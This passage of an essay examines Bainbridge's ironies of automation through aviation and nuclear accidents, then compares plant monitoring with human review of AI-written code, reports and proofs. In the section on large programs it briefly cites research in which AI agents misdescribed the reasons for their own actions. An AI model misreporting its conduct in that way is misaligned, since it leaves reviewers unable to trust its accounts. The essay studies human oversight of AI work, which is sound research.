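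Colleagues are another safeguard, one that most laboratory experiments leave out. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, argues for studying how a group of people and machines responds to a failure. One operator may still understand the situation when another has lost track of it, or may question a step that the others have accepted. This protection is strongest when crew members get their information from different sources. If they all follow the same procedure on the same screen, a false reading can mislead the whole crew.

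## What do accidents show about operators who had become monitors?

Laboratory studies of monitoring last a few hours, involve no real danger, and mostly test people who expect something to go wrong. Accidents do not have these limits, and investigators can often reconstruct what the operators did almost second by second. In the three best-known accidents, trained operators were supervising automation. Each accident involved a different failure and supports a different part of Bainbridge's argument.

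### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people. At about 2:02 the next morning (UTC), the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit and the autopilot flying at 35,000 feet. Eight minutes later the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. This timeline comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents.

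| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, after 29 seconds of wrong readings. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot applies full power and keeps raising the nose. |
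| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. This pilot mostly tried to raise it. Yet at first the aircraft had needed very little input from him. The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds and found that if he had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

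The BEA found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault, and never realized that the aircraft had stalled. An alarm signaled that the autopilot had disconnected, but not why. The investigators attributed the pilot's first abrupt movements to surprise, made worse by a lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude and by a change in how the aircraft responded to the controls. They were less sure why he kept raising the nose. He may have been concentrating on keeping the wings level, or acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the clouds.

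All three pilots had flown a simulator exercise with unreliable airspeed during the previous training season. They had little chance to practise flying by hand in cruise, when crews normally use the autopilot. The pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings, or one every 23 hours.

This accident illustrates the take-over half of Bainbridge's argument, because operators with little practice suddenly had to control a system in an unusual state. But "skill fade" may be the wrong name for the problem. The BEA criticized the lack of training in high-altitude handling, so the pilots may never have acquired the skill. Bainbridge's premise about operators' knowledge of the system's current state partly fits. The pilots knew their altitude, route and weather, but had to fly by hand while working out why the autopilot had disconnected. The 747 pilots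 in the simulator study had similar trouble when all their airspeed readings were wrong.

We can learn almost nothing from the accident about judging a machine's work. The autopilot made no bad decision for the crew to catch, and it signalled when it disconnected. The pilots did not act on a stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds, but boredom was not the reason. The BEA cited research showing that people under heavy load can fail to take in an alarm, whereas Bainbridge's premise about attention concerns watching a display on which very little happens.

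### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck the sea wall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013* records that the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service. The crew were making a visual approach.

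The aircraft was too high, and while correcting this the pilot reduced thrust by hand. This put the autothrottle, which sets engine power, into a mode that no longer controlled the speed. Strauch notes that the only sign was a small, silent change on a display. The engines stayed at idle and the speed fell to 106 knots. At 1.5 seconds before impact, a crew member called for the crew to abandon the landing. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft could no longer climb away by the time the crew realised they had to.

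The NTSB found that the probable causes were that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, did not monitor airspeed adequately, and decided late to abandon the landing. It also found that Boeing's documentation had described the automatic systems inadequately. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reported that the board's acting chairman said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems" that they did not fully understand.

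The pilots' main failure was not looking at the speed display. They knew that speed matters on an approach and could read the display, so they had the knowledge to judge what they would have seen. They were busy with the descent, much like the people in Parasuraman's experiments who neglected the automated gauges while doing other tasks. Mackworth's clock is a poor model for their lapse because they had not been staring at a quiet panel.

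Lack of practice at manual flying may also have contributed. According to Strauch, the airline required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. A pilot who seldom controls speed by hand may lose the habit of checking it. However, more manual flying would not have taught the crew when the autothrottle stops holding the speed. Strauch reports that the airline's managers and flight instructors did not know about this feature either. Bainbridge focused mostly on what people know about the process they control, but these pilots also needed to understand the automation that controlled it.

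### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

The operators at Three Mile Island judged how much water the reactor had by the level in the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the pressure high enough to stop the cooling water boiling. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), plants train operators carefully to watch this level because it normally shows whether the reactor has enough water. On the morning of the accident, the level rose while the plant was losing water. This was partly because the water in the reactor had heated up and expanded,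 according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*.

Two minutes into the accident, the pressure dropped sharply and emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the high water level, feared that the system was filling up completely, and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the reactor core then lay above the water for long periods and suffered severe damage. The *Report Of The President's Commission* on the accident at Three Mile Island concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

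The pumps' automatic start was correct, and the operators caused the damage by overriding it. This is the strongest of the three cases for the premise that the person judging the machine is outmatched by it. Bainbridge asked whose decision should stand when the computer and the operator disagree, and here it should have been the computer's. But starting the pumps was a simple response, and its success on one morning does not show that people should always defer to automation. Other equipment at the same plant had failed, and no automatic system had closed off the leak.

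The operators watched the level closely and overrode the automation, but they misunderstood what they saw. Neither inattention nor complacency about the automation can explain that error. Lack of practice is also a doubtful explanation, because they were applying a rule they had learned well. Their training simulator could not show the level rising while the pressure fell, so more hours on it might only have strengthened the habit that misled them. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the plant's managers and engineers also had difficulty analysing events.

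This counts against a simple version of the dependence premise. A monitor may need to know how to run a plant to judge its automation, but that knowledge is not enough when a fault changes what a familiar reading means.

### Strauch's case that the ironies remain unresolved

Strauch's 2018 review describes more accidents, from several industries. He worked for the NTSB and took part in four of the investigations.

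In one 1985 accident, a Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot compensated with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots recovered and landed the damaged aircraft. Strauch emphasises how hard it is to monitor for hours, but the accident also closely matches Bainbridge's point that automatic control can hide a fault until it is beyond control.

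Another case matches her prediction that someone who takes over may make the process swing back and forth. The captain and staff captain of a cruise ship gave its automatic navigation system unsuitable settings, then left the bridge to the second mate. When the ship began to turn too sharply, he took the wheel and made the swings worse. The ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. He did not know his superiors' settings, so this is better evidence for the current-state premise than for disuse.

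In 2010, an oil pipeline burst in Michigan and set off alarms almost at once in a control room in Canada. For 17 hours the operators blamed a harmless gap in the flow, and they twice restarted the pumps, which pushed more oil out. Their supervisors accepted the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had warned that calling a supervisor does not help if the supervisor is out of practice too.

Strauch calls the ironies unresolved for several reasons. No designer can guarantee a system without faults, so companies and the public will keep wanting people in charge, and those people will keep making errors. Designers also add more functions than operators need or can master in training. Training costs money and brings in no revenue, so companies have little reason to exceed what regulators require. A 2013 review by the US Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots often learn to use the automation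 on their own, during ordinary flights.

He also points out that the same error can recur despite thorough investigation. Twice before Asiana 214, pilots had left speed control to an autothrottle and failed to notice that the speed was wrong, though in those cases the autothrottle had malfunctioned. In 1984 an aircraft landed 30 knots too fast in New York and ran off the runway, and in 2009 another slowed from a selected 144 knots to 107 and crashed near Amsterdam.

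Strauch shows convincingly that Bainbridge described real ways that automated systems fail. He shows much less about how common these failures are, because he chose accidents that illustrate her points and did not count those that don't.

### The take-overs that nobody investigates

When an operator takes over successfully, there is usually no accident to investigate, so accident reports show how take-overs fail but not how often. They can also make monitoring look dangerous just because it is common. If automation did most of the flying on 95% of flights and had no effect on safety, about 95% of accidents would still happen on those flights.

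The Air France investigation provides rare evidence about similar incidents that did not end in accidents. The BEA studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, but every crew kept the aircraft within its safe limits and later re-engaged the autopilot. Apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

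These flights are evidence against the idea that monitors generally cannot take over, but they are weaker evidence about the crews' understanding. Four crews did not identify the fault, and the BEA found no sign that any of the 13 had applied the procedure for it. The speed readings never stayed wrong for longer than three minutes and twenty seconds at a time. In most cases, the crew only had to hold the aircraft steady until the readings came back, so they could succeed without diagnosing the fault. The sample is also selective because it includes only flights with both recorded data and crew reports.

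A broader objection is that flying became safer as automation spread. Strauch writes that two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States in 1983. When he was writing in 2017, the last fatal airline accident there was Asiana 214, and the one before that was in 2009. Since 1983, US airlines had replaced almost all their aircraft with highly automated ones. He attributes the improvement partly to more reliable equipment and partly to better procedures, oversight and training, and also mentions systems that warn pilots of high ground and other aircraft. We therefore cannot tell from the overall trend how much automated flying contributed.

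A falling accident rate is also compatible with Bainbridge's argument. In a simplified model that counts only accidents following a take-over,

*accident rate = rate of necessary take-overs × chance that a take-over fails*

Suppose that pilots once had to take over on 100 of every million flights and failed 1% of the time, resulting in one accident per million flights. Better automation reduces the take-overs to 10, but pilots now have less practice and fail 3% of the time. The accident rate falls to 0.3 per million even though pilots are three times as likely to fail when they take over. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't tell from the accident rate alone whether monitors are getting worse at taking over. The accident rate still matters for deciding what an airline should do. In this example, returning to the old arrangement would preserve the pilots' skill but cause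 more than three times as many accidents.

### Lost skill or bad design?

Hollnagel and Dekker argue that their field, human factors, wrongly treats operators as unreliable machine parts whose variability designers should restrict with procedures or eliminate through training or automation. In their view, designers cannot foresee all the conditions of real work, so systems function only because people adapt. In one study they describe, hospital staff had to reconfigure a new monitoring screen before each heart operation to follow rapid changes in the patient's blood pressure. Restricting what operators can do may therefore prevent the adaptation that keeps the system safe.

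Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had software that could push the nose down, which was meant to smooth out differences between it and earlier 737s. Boeing insisted that pilots moving from those earlier models needed no extra training, and neither pilots nor airlines knew that the software existed. An investigator who asked only whether the pilots had become rusty would miss the main problem, because practice on the older model could not have taught them about the software.

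The objection also applies to the three earlier accidents. On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings of the wings' angle to the air. When the pilot finally lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to bring the problem back. Asiana's pilots had only a small visual cue that the autothrottle had stopped controlling their speed. At Three Mile Island, the light showed the command sent to the valve, and nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position.

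Bainbridge would have agreed with much of this, since she saw designers' errors as a major source of trouble. Her argument also explains why poor design is so harmful when operators only monitor, because they have less practice and less recent information to help them make up for a misleading display. But Hollnagel and Dekker's argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often people's adaptations help or do harm. Three Mile Island is an awkward case for anyone who trusts human intervention, though they could reply that its operators followed their training too faithfully.

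Lost skill and bad design can also contribute to the same accident. Investigators can test for both by putting several well-practised crews in a simulator with the same displays and fault as in the accident. If most of them make the same mistake, extra practice is unlikely to be the main remedy. If they cope and crews with less practice don't, loss of practice matters, though the design may still be partly to blame for demanding so much skill.

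## How does reviewing AI-written work differ from running a plant?

The crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes to recover an aircraft that kept falling while they tried to understand what was wrong. A reviewer of AI-written work decides whether to accept, correct or reject a finished report or program, which does not change while they check it. Much of Bainbridge's argument depends on time pressure, so it may not apply to reviewers, though several researchers think it does.

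### The case for the analogy

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) make this case in most detail in *Ironies of Generative AI*, which compares decades of research on cockpits and plants with early studies of people using generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images). In both, they find that people who used to produce something now spend much of their time evaluating what a machine produces. Some programmers said working with an AI coding assistant felt like a "proofreading task".

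Vaithilingam and colleagues compared programming with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, to programming with ordinary autocomplete. With Copilot, people failed to finish their tasks more often, and when they did finish, they were no faster. They had trouble fixing the generated code because they had no intuition about where the fault might be. A participant in another study said they understood generated code less well than code they had written themselves.

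Simkute and colleagues also draw a parallel in how people handle large amounts of output. Stock exchange traders who moved from making trades to monitoring them could not keep up in real time, so they watched at a more general level and missed more trades. Bainbridge expected much the same of plant monitors. Programmers shown many code suggestions likewise scanned for familiar keywords and structures.

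Most of this evidence concerns early versions of Copilot, and Simkute and colleagues set out to explain lost productivity. But a slow reviewer can still judge well, since someone who puzzles over unfamiliar code for an hour may reject it for a good reason. A study of law exams comes closer to Bainbridge's concern, because people who had AI help were more likely to miss hidden issues.

Simkute and colleagues also describe the programmers' trouble with generated code as reduced situation awareness, which stretches the term. A plant operator loses track of a process while it is changing. The generated code stayed the same, and these programmers had not yet understood it but could do so by reading more.

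In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that people will face the problems Bainbridge described as long as they have to make up for an AI system's shortcomings. She adds that AI creates further problems, because people cannot inspect the rules a system has learned and the system may change after they have got used to it. Her examples of AI come from early 2023, but one of her points is about people rather than AI systems. In a meta-analysis of 37 studies, she found very little correlation between how well people thought they understood a situation and how well they actually understood it. Even a reviewer with plenty of time may therefore stop reading too soon, wrongly believing that they understand the work.

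### What a reviewer can do that an operator cannot

A document or program doesn't change during review, so reviewers who lose track of an argument can go back and reread it, while an operator's picture of the plant goes out of date as they build it. This greatly weakens the current-state premise for any piece of work short enough to read. Reviewers also have time to study explanations of the AI system's output. Endsley considers such explanations of limited use to people who must decide in real time. But the extra time does not weaken the disuse premise.

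Reviewers can also reject the work, delay it or ask for another version. Bainbridge thought that if a plant was simple and cheap to shut down, the straightforward solution was to do so automatically. The hard cases were processes that someone had to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. Rejecting a draft usually takes very little effort, so much of Bainbridge's argument about people having to take over from the machine doesn't apply, although the reviewer still has to recognise that the draft deserves rejection.

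But asking for another version can take a lot of time. Simkute and colleagues describe novice programmers who kept trying to get useful code from Copilot without writing any themselves. Once a company starts using an AI-written program, its programmers may also have to repair it while customers wait, which is a take-over in Bainbridge's sense.

Besides reading AI-written work, reviewers can run a program, compare a quotation with its source or recalculate a total. An operator cannot try an action on a live plant to see whether it would cause an explosion. The reviewer's checks weaken the dependence premise, since a person may be able to test work that they could not produce. But a test covers only the cases that somebody thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that even experienced developers sometimes assume code is correct because it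 passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program.

Whether the attention premise applies depends on how often the machine makes mistakes. A reviewer who checks ten pieces of work a day, one in five of them seriously faulty, comes across about two faults a day. Reading is also more active than watching a clock, so this reviewer should stay more alert than Mackworth's volunteers did. But if only one piece in a hundred is faulty, the reviewer sees a fault about once every two weeks. Frequent faults help only if the reviewer finds out about them. Someone who approves a faulty contract may not hear of it for years, and in the meantime will think their checking is working well.

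Finally, a reviewer can read every line of the program or every sentence of the report, whereas an operator looks at readings from inside a vessel. Reviewers may learn a new method from the work, and reading it could weaken the disuse premise by giving them some practice in thinking about the task. But Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they took it in without thinking. A very readable explanation from an AI system may have the same drawback.

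### What an operator has that a reviewer lacks

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Some faults in AI-written work are obvious, such as a program that will not run. But no alarm alerts the reviewer to a plausible false statement in a report, or to a program that runs but gives a slightly wrong answer. This strengthens the attention premise, because the reviewer has to look for such faults without knowing whether there are any.

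Knowing the mistakes people make may also help reviewers less than they expect. Simkute and colleagues quote an earlier review which found that AI systems introduce subtle bugs unlike those of human programmers. A senior programmer who knows where junior colleagues usually make mistakes may look in the wrong places.

Many operators also have a target value. If a vessel should be at 180 degrees and the display shows 195, they know something is wrong. A report or a design has no such number, and Mitchell and colleagues note that long text and code often have no single correct answer to check against. Experts also sometimes disagree about quality. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses an OpenAI study in which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compared AI-written and human work from 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. Agreement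 between the graders was limited.

The argument that people need practice at a task to judge a machine's work is stronger for reviewing AI-written work than for running a plant, because reviewers have no target value to check against. Nobody can display the correct answer or teach it in advance, so reviewers need their own standard, which people usually develop by doing the work.

Fluent prose also makes errors in AI-written work harder to notice. In human writing, a muddled paragraph often means that the writer was confused, so readers use style as a clue to substance. An AI system can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Endsley adds that people judge information by its source, its age and any conflicting evidence, and that a confident answer in natural language can hide all of these. Citations show the source, but Mitchell and colleagues report that people may take the mere presence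 of citations as a sign of accuracy.

De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, expect fluent writing to raise the scores people give business ideas, whether or not the ideas are good. They offer a framework based on earlier research, not a new experiment, so the size of the effect in ordinary reviewing is uncertain. If they are right, reviewers depend even more on knowing the subject, because they can no longer use poor writing as a warning.

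An AI system can also produce more than anyone can read. A written report, unlike a running plant, doesn't change while someone checks it, but much of that advantage is lost when a reviewer has a hundred reports to approve by Friday. The volume strengthens the premises that people struggle to stay attentive while monitoring a machine and that the machine outmatches the person judging it. Studies would have to measure what reviewers actually do as the pile grows.

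The system may also change. A paper mill operator could spend years learning one controller, but a software company can replace the model behind its service overnight. A reviewer who has learned that a system invents dates but gets names right may find that the next version gets dates right but invents names. Like the pilots of Asiana 214, reviewers need to understand the machine as well as the task. None of Bainbridge's premises quite covers this need.

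### Who understands the whole program?

Re-reading works for a ten-page report, but not for a program of several hundred thousand lines. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory. Programmers who have this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it supports, why they wrote it that way, and how best to change it to do something new. Naur did not think anyone could write all of this down.

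In one of his two cases, a group had built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can carry out. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. They had the full text of the program and extensive documentation, and they could ask the first group for advice. Even so, in several major instances they proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, although the existing structure already offered a simple solution and the documentation discussed it at length. The first group saw the problem at once. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance, and after about ten years their additions had made its original structure useless.

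Naur's other case was a 200,000-line system for monitoring industrial production. The producer's programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text. Programmers at the sites that used the system had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's programmers could easily solve.

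The compiler case shows why testing may not be enough. Naur wrote that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that are "all correct" in how the program then behaves, although some fit the program's design and others are clumsy patches. A reviewer can test whether a change works, but they need to understand the whole program to judge whether it will make later changes harder.

For a large program, an understanding of how the parts fit together takes the place of the plant operator's running picture. This understanding lasts much longer, but each accepted change makes part of it out of date. If an AI system writes most of the changes and reviewers look only at the lines in front of them, eventually nobody may have it. Naur called this understanding the program's theory, and he considered a program dead once the team that held the theory had dissolved, even if the program still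 ran and gave useful results. A program that an AI system writes and nobody studies meets that definition from the start.

Naur also claimed that rebuilding the theory of a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". Two cases from his own and his colleagues' experience cannot establish that. The group that extended the compiler did produce a working one, though with the first group's advice. Today's reviewers can also question an AI system about any part of a program for as long as they like. Its answers might be as useful as that advice, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents misdescribed the reasons for their own actions.

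His preferred remedy for a dead program was to throw it away and have a new team solve the problem afresh. AI makes the rewriting much easier, but the new team was supposed to come to understand the program by writing it, and they won't if the AI system writes the replacement too.

### Checking a machine that is better at the work

Mathematics now has an extreme case of the problem Bainbridge described, in which a person must judge the work of a machine more capable than they are. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include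 a solution to a problem open since the 1940s, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

A person who could not have found a proof may still be able to check it. Most people would need a while to factor 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that it equals 83 × 97. Readers can check a proof in a similar way, because each step has to follow from the earlier ones, no matter who wrote it. This weakens Bainbridge's authority argument, because people can settle a disagreement about a step by examining it, whichever side is usually right.

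Many of the manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, even if tired human readers missed it. But Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had such a version, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. The day after publication, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. People can evidently find mistakes in such work, but one day's corrections give little evidence of how many remain.

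Proofs without a Lean version are hard for readers to check. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about a challenge with ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes an estimate that the AI systems together solved perhaps eight problems in the challenge's first round and also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". The systems' work sometimes contained a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

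The speed problem Bainbridge described therefore becomes a problem of volume. A proof can be checked at any time, but there may not be enough specialists to check them all. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results had no Lean version. If a specialist needs a month to check each one, checking them all would take 18 years of expert work, although each took the model the equivalent of only a few hours.

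Lean also checks only part of what a reviewer wants to know. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper, and decide whether the result is new or important. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released a paper of nearly 250 pages with solutions to ten open problems. It came with Lean versions (Willison, 2026). Within days, according to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. These experts had not solved the problems themselves, but they knew the literature, probably because they worked in the field. So Lean weakens the dependence premise for correctness but not for originality.

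The authority argument is much stronger where nobody can check the steps. Margondai and colleagues describe a test on 304 difficult medical cases, in which an AI system gave the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time and 21 doctors averaged 20%. If a doctor with that score and the system disagree and one of them is right, it will be the system at least four times out of five, so a doctor who always overruled it would do a lot of harm. The test put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they were generalists without search engines or colleagues to consult, and the researchers had ties to the system's maker. But it shows how far a system could outperform the person reviewing its work. A doctor in that position might contribute most by checking whether the system had overlooked something in the patient's record, instead of comparing its diagnosis with their own.

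Margondai and colleagues conclude that AI has overtaken experts mostly on tasks that are well specified and easy to evaluate. If so, reviewers are often most outmatched on the tasks where automatic checks can help them most. The most worrying work is where the AI system's judgement is better than the reviewer's but nobody can confirm it until much later.

### A day for 400 lines, two minutes for a vessel

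Suppose an electricity company wants to let customers change tariffs mid-month. An AI system writes a 400-line change to the billing program, and Dana has a working day to review it. Meanwhile, Eric is monitoring a chemical plant when an alarm indicates that a vessel's automatic cooling has failed, and he has two minutes to act.

The billing change wrongly charges customers twice for the day of the switch, once at the old rate and once at the new one. It also conflicts with code in a distant part of the program that calculates refunds on the assumption that every customer has a single tariff each month.

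Eric and Dana are both left to judge a machine's work, but only Eric has to take over at once. Dana can send the code back or keep the old program running for another week. Her position would be more like his if the company had already released the change and wrong bills were going out every hour.

Neither Eric nor Dana has done the job by hand for two years, so the premise that skills fade with disuse applies to both. Eric has to remember which valve to open and how far. Dana can look up any details of the programming language that she has forgotten, but she still has to suspect a problem before she can check for it.

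Eric and Dana differ most in what they know about the current state. Eric has 120 seconds to find out how fast the temperature is rising and which pumps still work. Dana has 480 minutes to review 400 lines, or more than a minute for each. That should be enough to work out what the new code does, but it is not enough to learn the rest of a large program, and the refund problem is not visible anywhere in the 400 lines.

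The dependence premise also applies differently to the two faults. Dana can find the double charge by working out the bill by hand for a customer who switches on the 11th of a 30-day month. The customer should pay for 10 days at the old rate and 20 at the new one, but the program charges for 31 days. Someone in the billing department who has never written code could do this test. Finding the refund problem takes someone who knows that refunds depend on tariffs, most likely a person who once worked on that part of the program.

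Eric may have been watching a quiet display for hours, but the alarm alerts him to a problem. Dana starts her review fresh, but nothing alerts her to the mistake. The AI system wrote both the code and the tests using the same mistaken rule, so every test passes.

The AI system may be a better programmer than Dana, but the 31-day bill is wrong no matter who points it out. The system's speed could matter more. If it writes ten changes of this size every day and she has to approve them all, an eight-hour day gives her 48 minutes for each, or about seven seconds a line. She would then have to choose what to read, and her main advantage over Eric would shrink.

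### What should studies of reviewers find?

| Premise | How far it applies to reviewers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover tasks | Partly | They still have to judge, but seldom have to take over at once |
| Disuse | Probably as much as to operators | They stop producing the work, though reading it may give some practice |
| Current state | Little for short work, a great deal for large programs | They can re-read a report but not a program of 200,000 lines |
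| Dependence | Less if they can test the work, more if there is no agreed standard | A test can replace skill only if someone knows what to test |
| Attention | Less while faults are common, perhaps more once they are rare | No alarm sounds for a plausible error |
| Outmatched judge | Little for work that a computer can check, a great deal for expert judgement | The volume of work can also bring back time pressure |

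Researchers could test this account by planting known faults in AI-written work and varying the conditions. It leads to five predictions:

1. Extra time should help reviewers find faults that are visible in the work itself, but do much less for faults that depend on the rest of a large program. If it helps equally with both, Naur's concern is exaggerated. If it helps with neither, reviewers are more like plant operators than they appear.
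2. People who still do the work should find more faults than equally experienced people who have stopped. The gap should be wide for work such as strategy papers and narrow for work that both groups can test. If there is no gap even for strategy papers, the dependence premise fails for reviewers.
3. Reviewers should miss more errors in a polished report than in a clumsy one with the same content. If they catch the same number in both, fluency is a smaller danger than Endsley and De Freitas and colleagues suggest.
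4. Reviewers who learn promptly which faults they missed should stay more alert than those who never find out, even when both groups see the same number of faults. If feedback makes no difference, frequent errors may not protect reviewers as much as the comparison with Mackworth's volunteers implies.
5. When a computer has already checked a proof, a mathematician's own ability to prove such results should have little effect on whether they accept a false one. It should still help them to notice borrowed ideas. If mathematicians from other fields notice these just as often, even that part of the judgement does not depend on having done the work.

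## Do reviewers check less as AI-written work gets better and more plentiful?

A reviewer who still knows the subject well can miss a fault in AI-written work by not checking or by deferring to the AI system. Bainbridge's premise about attention suggests that reviewers will check less as faults become rarer. If most faults are missed for these two reasons, reviewers may need more time or a stronger reason to check rather than retraining.

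### Recruiters who knew how good their AI was

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua reported an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications to decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications used data on real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

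Some recruiters worked alone. The others each saw recommendations from an AI system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. They knew roughly how accurate their system was, and practised on 12 applications with feedback. The results come from the remaining 32 applications.

| AI system | Correct decisions | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
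| None | 72% | – | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters in this experiment made almost the same share of correct decisions with each of the two imperfect AI systems, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .52). On a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, they did better with the weaker system by a borderline margin (p = .05 or .06, depending on the statistical controls). These results give only weak support to the claim the experiment is usually cited for, that recruiters did worse with a better AI system.

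The difference in time is clearer. Recruiters spent about 30 seconds on an application with the weaker system and 19 with the better one. Recruiters with no AI spent 20 seconds, so the better system hardly reduced effort, while the weaker one seems to have made people more careful.

Dell'Acqua had used a simple model to predict a loss of accuracy. In the model, careful checking always gives the right answer, but recruiters check only when a mistake is likely enough to justify the effort. As the AI system improves, they check less of its advice and stop catching the mistakes that remain. In this model, a useless system and a perfect one both lead to perfect decisions, and every system in between leads to some errors.

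The model doesn't fit these recruiters well, because they were wrong 28% of the time working alone. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% system would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation. They scored 74% because they overruled it too often. The averages in the table imply that they reversed about half of its mistakes, but also about a fifth of its correct recommendations. The same calculation for the weaker system implies that recruiters reversed about 95% of its mistakes, which is hard to believe given their error rate alone, so these figures may be unreliable.

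Collins expects a replication to find the same difference in time, but not the same difference in accuracy. He also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as percentages. Recruiters read that the better system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have mattered more than the quality of the system. There seems to be no direct replication, although the HBS AI Institute at Harvard still presented the study as foundational in 2026.

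A related experiment suggests that people's attitudes to AI also matter. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. People who were sceptical of AI detected errors better, and people who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions. This looks like deference, but researchers can't randomly assign scepticism, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

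### What workers say about their own checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they used it for. People who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking, which included checking its output, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more critical thinking. Some said they lacked the time, motivation or subject knowledge to check.

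This fits the idea that people check less when they expect the AI to be right, but their confidence may have been justified. Someone who asks an AI to alphabetize a list has good reason to trust it and little to think about. The researchers did not test the finished work, so we can't tell whether people who reported less thinking missed more errors. A single survey also can't show whether the same people check less as AI improves.

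People can also misjudge how they work with AI. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. If people can be wrong about something as simple as time, their reports of how carefully they thought are even less reliable.

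### Who reviewed the extra code?

Records of software development show what reviewers did, not just what they remember. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the program.

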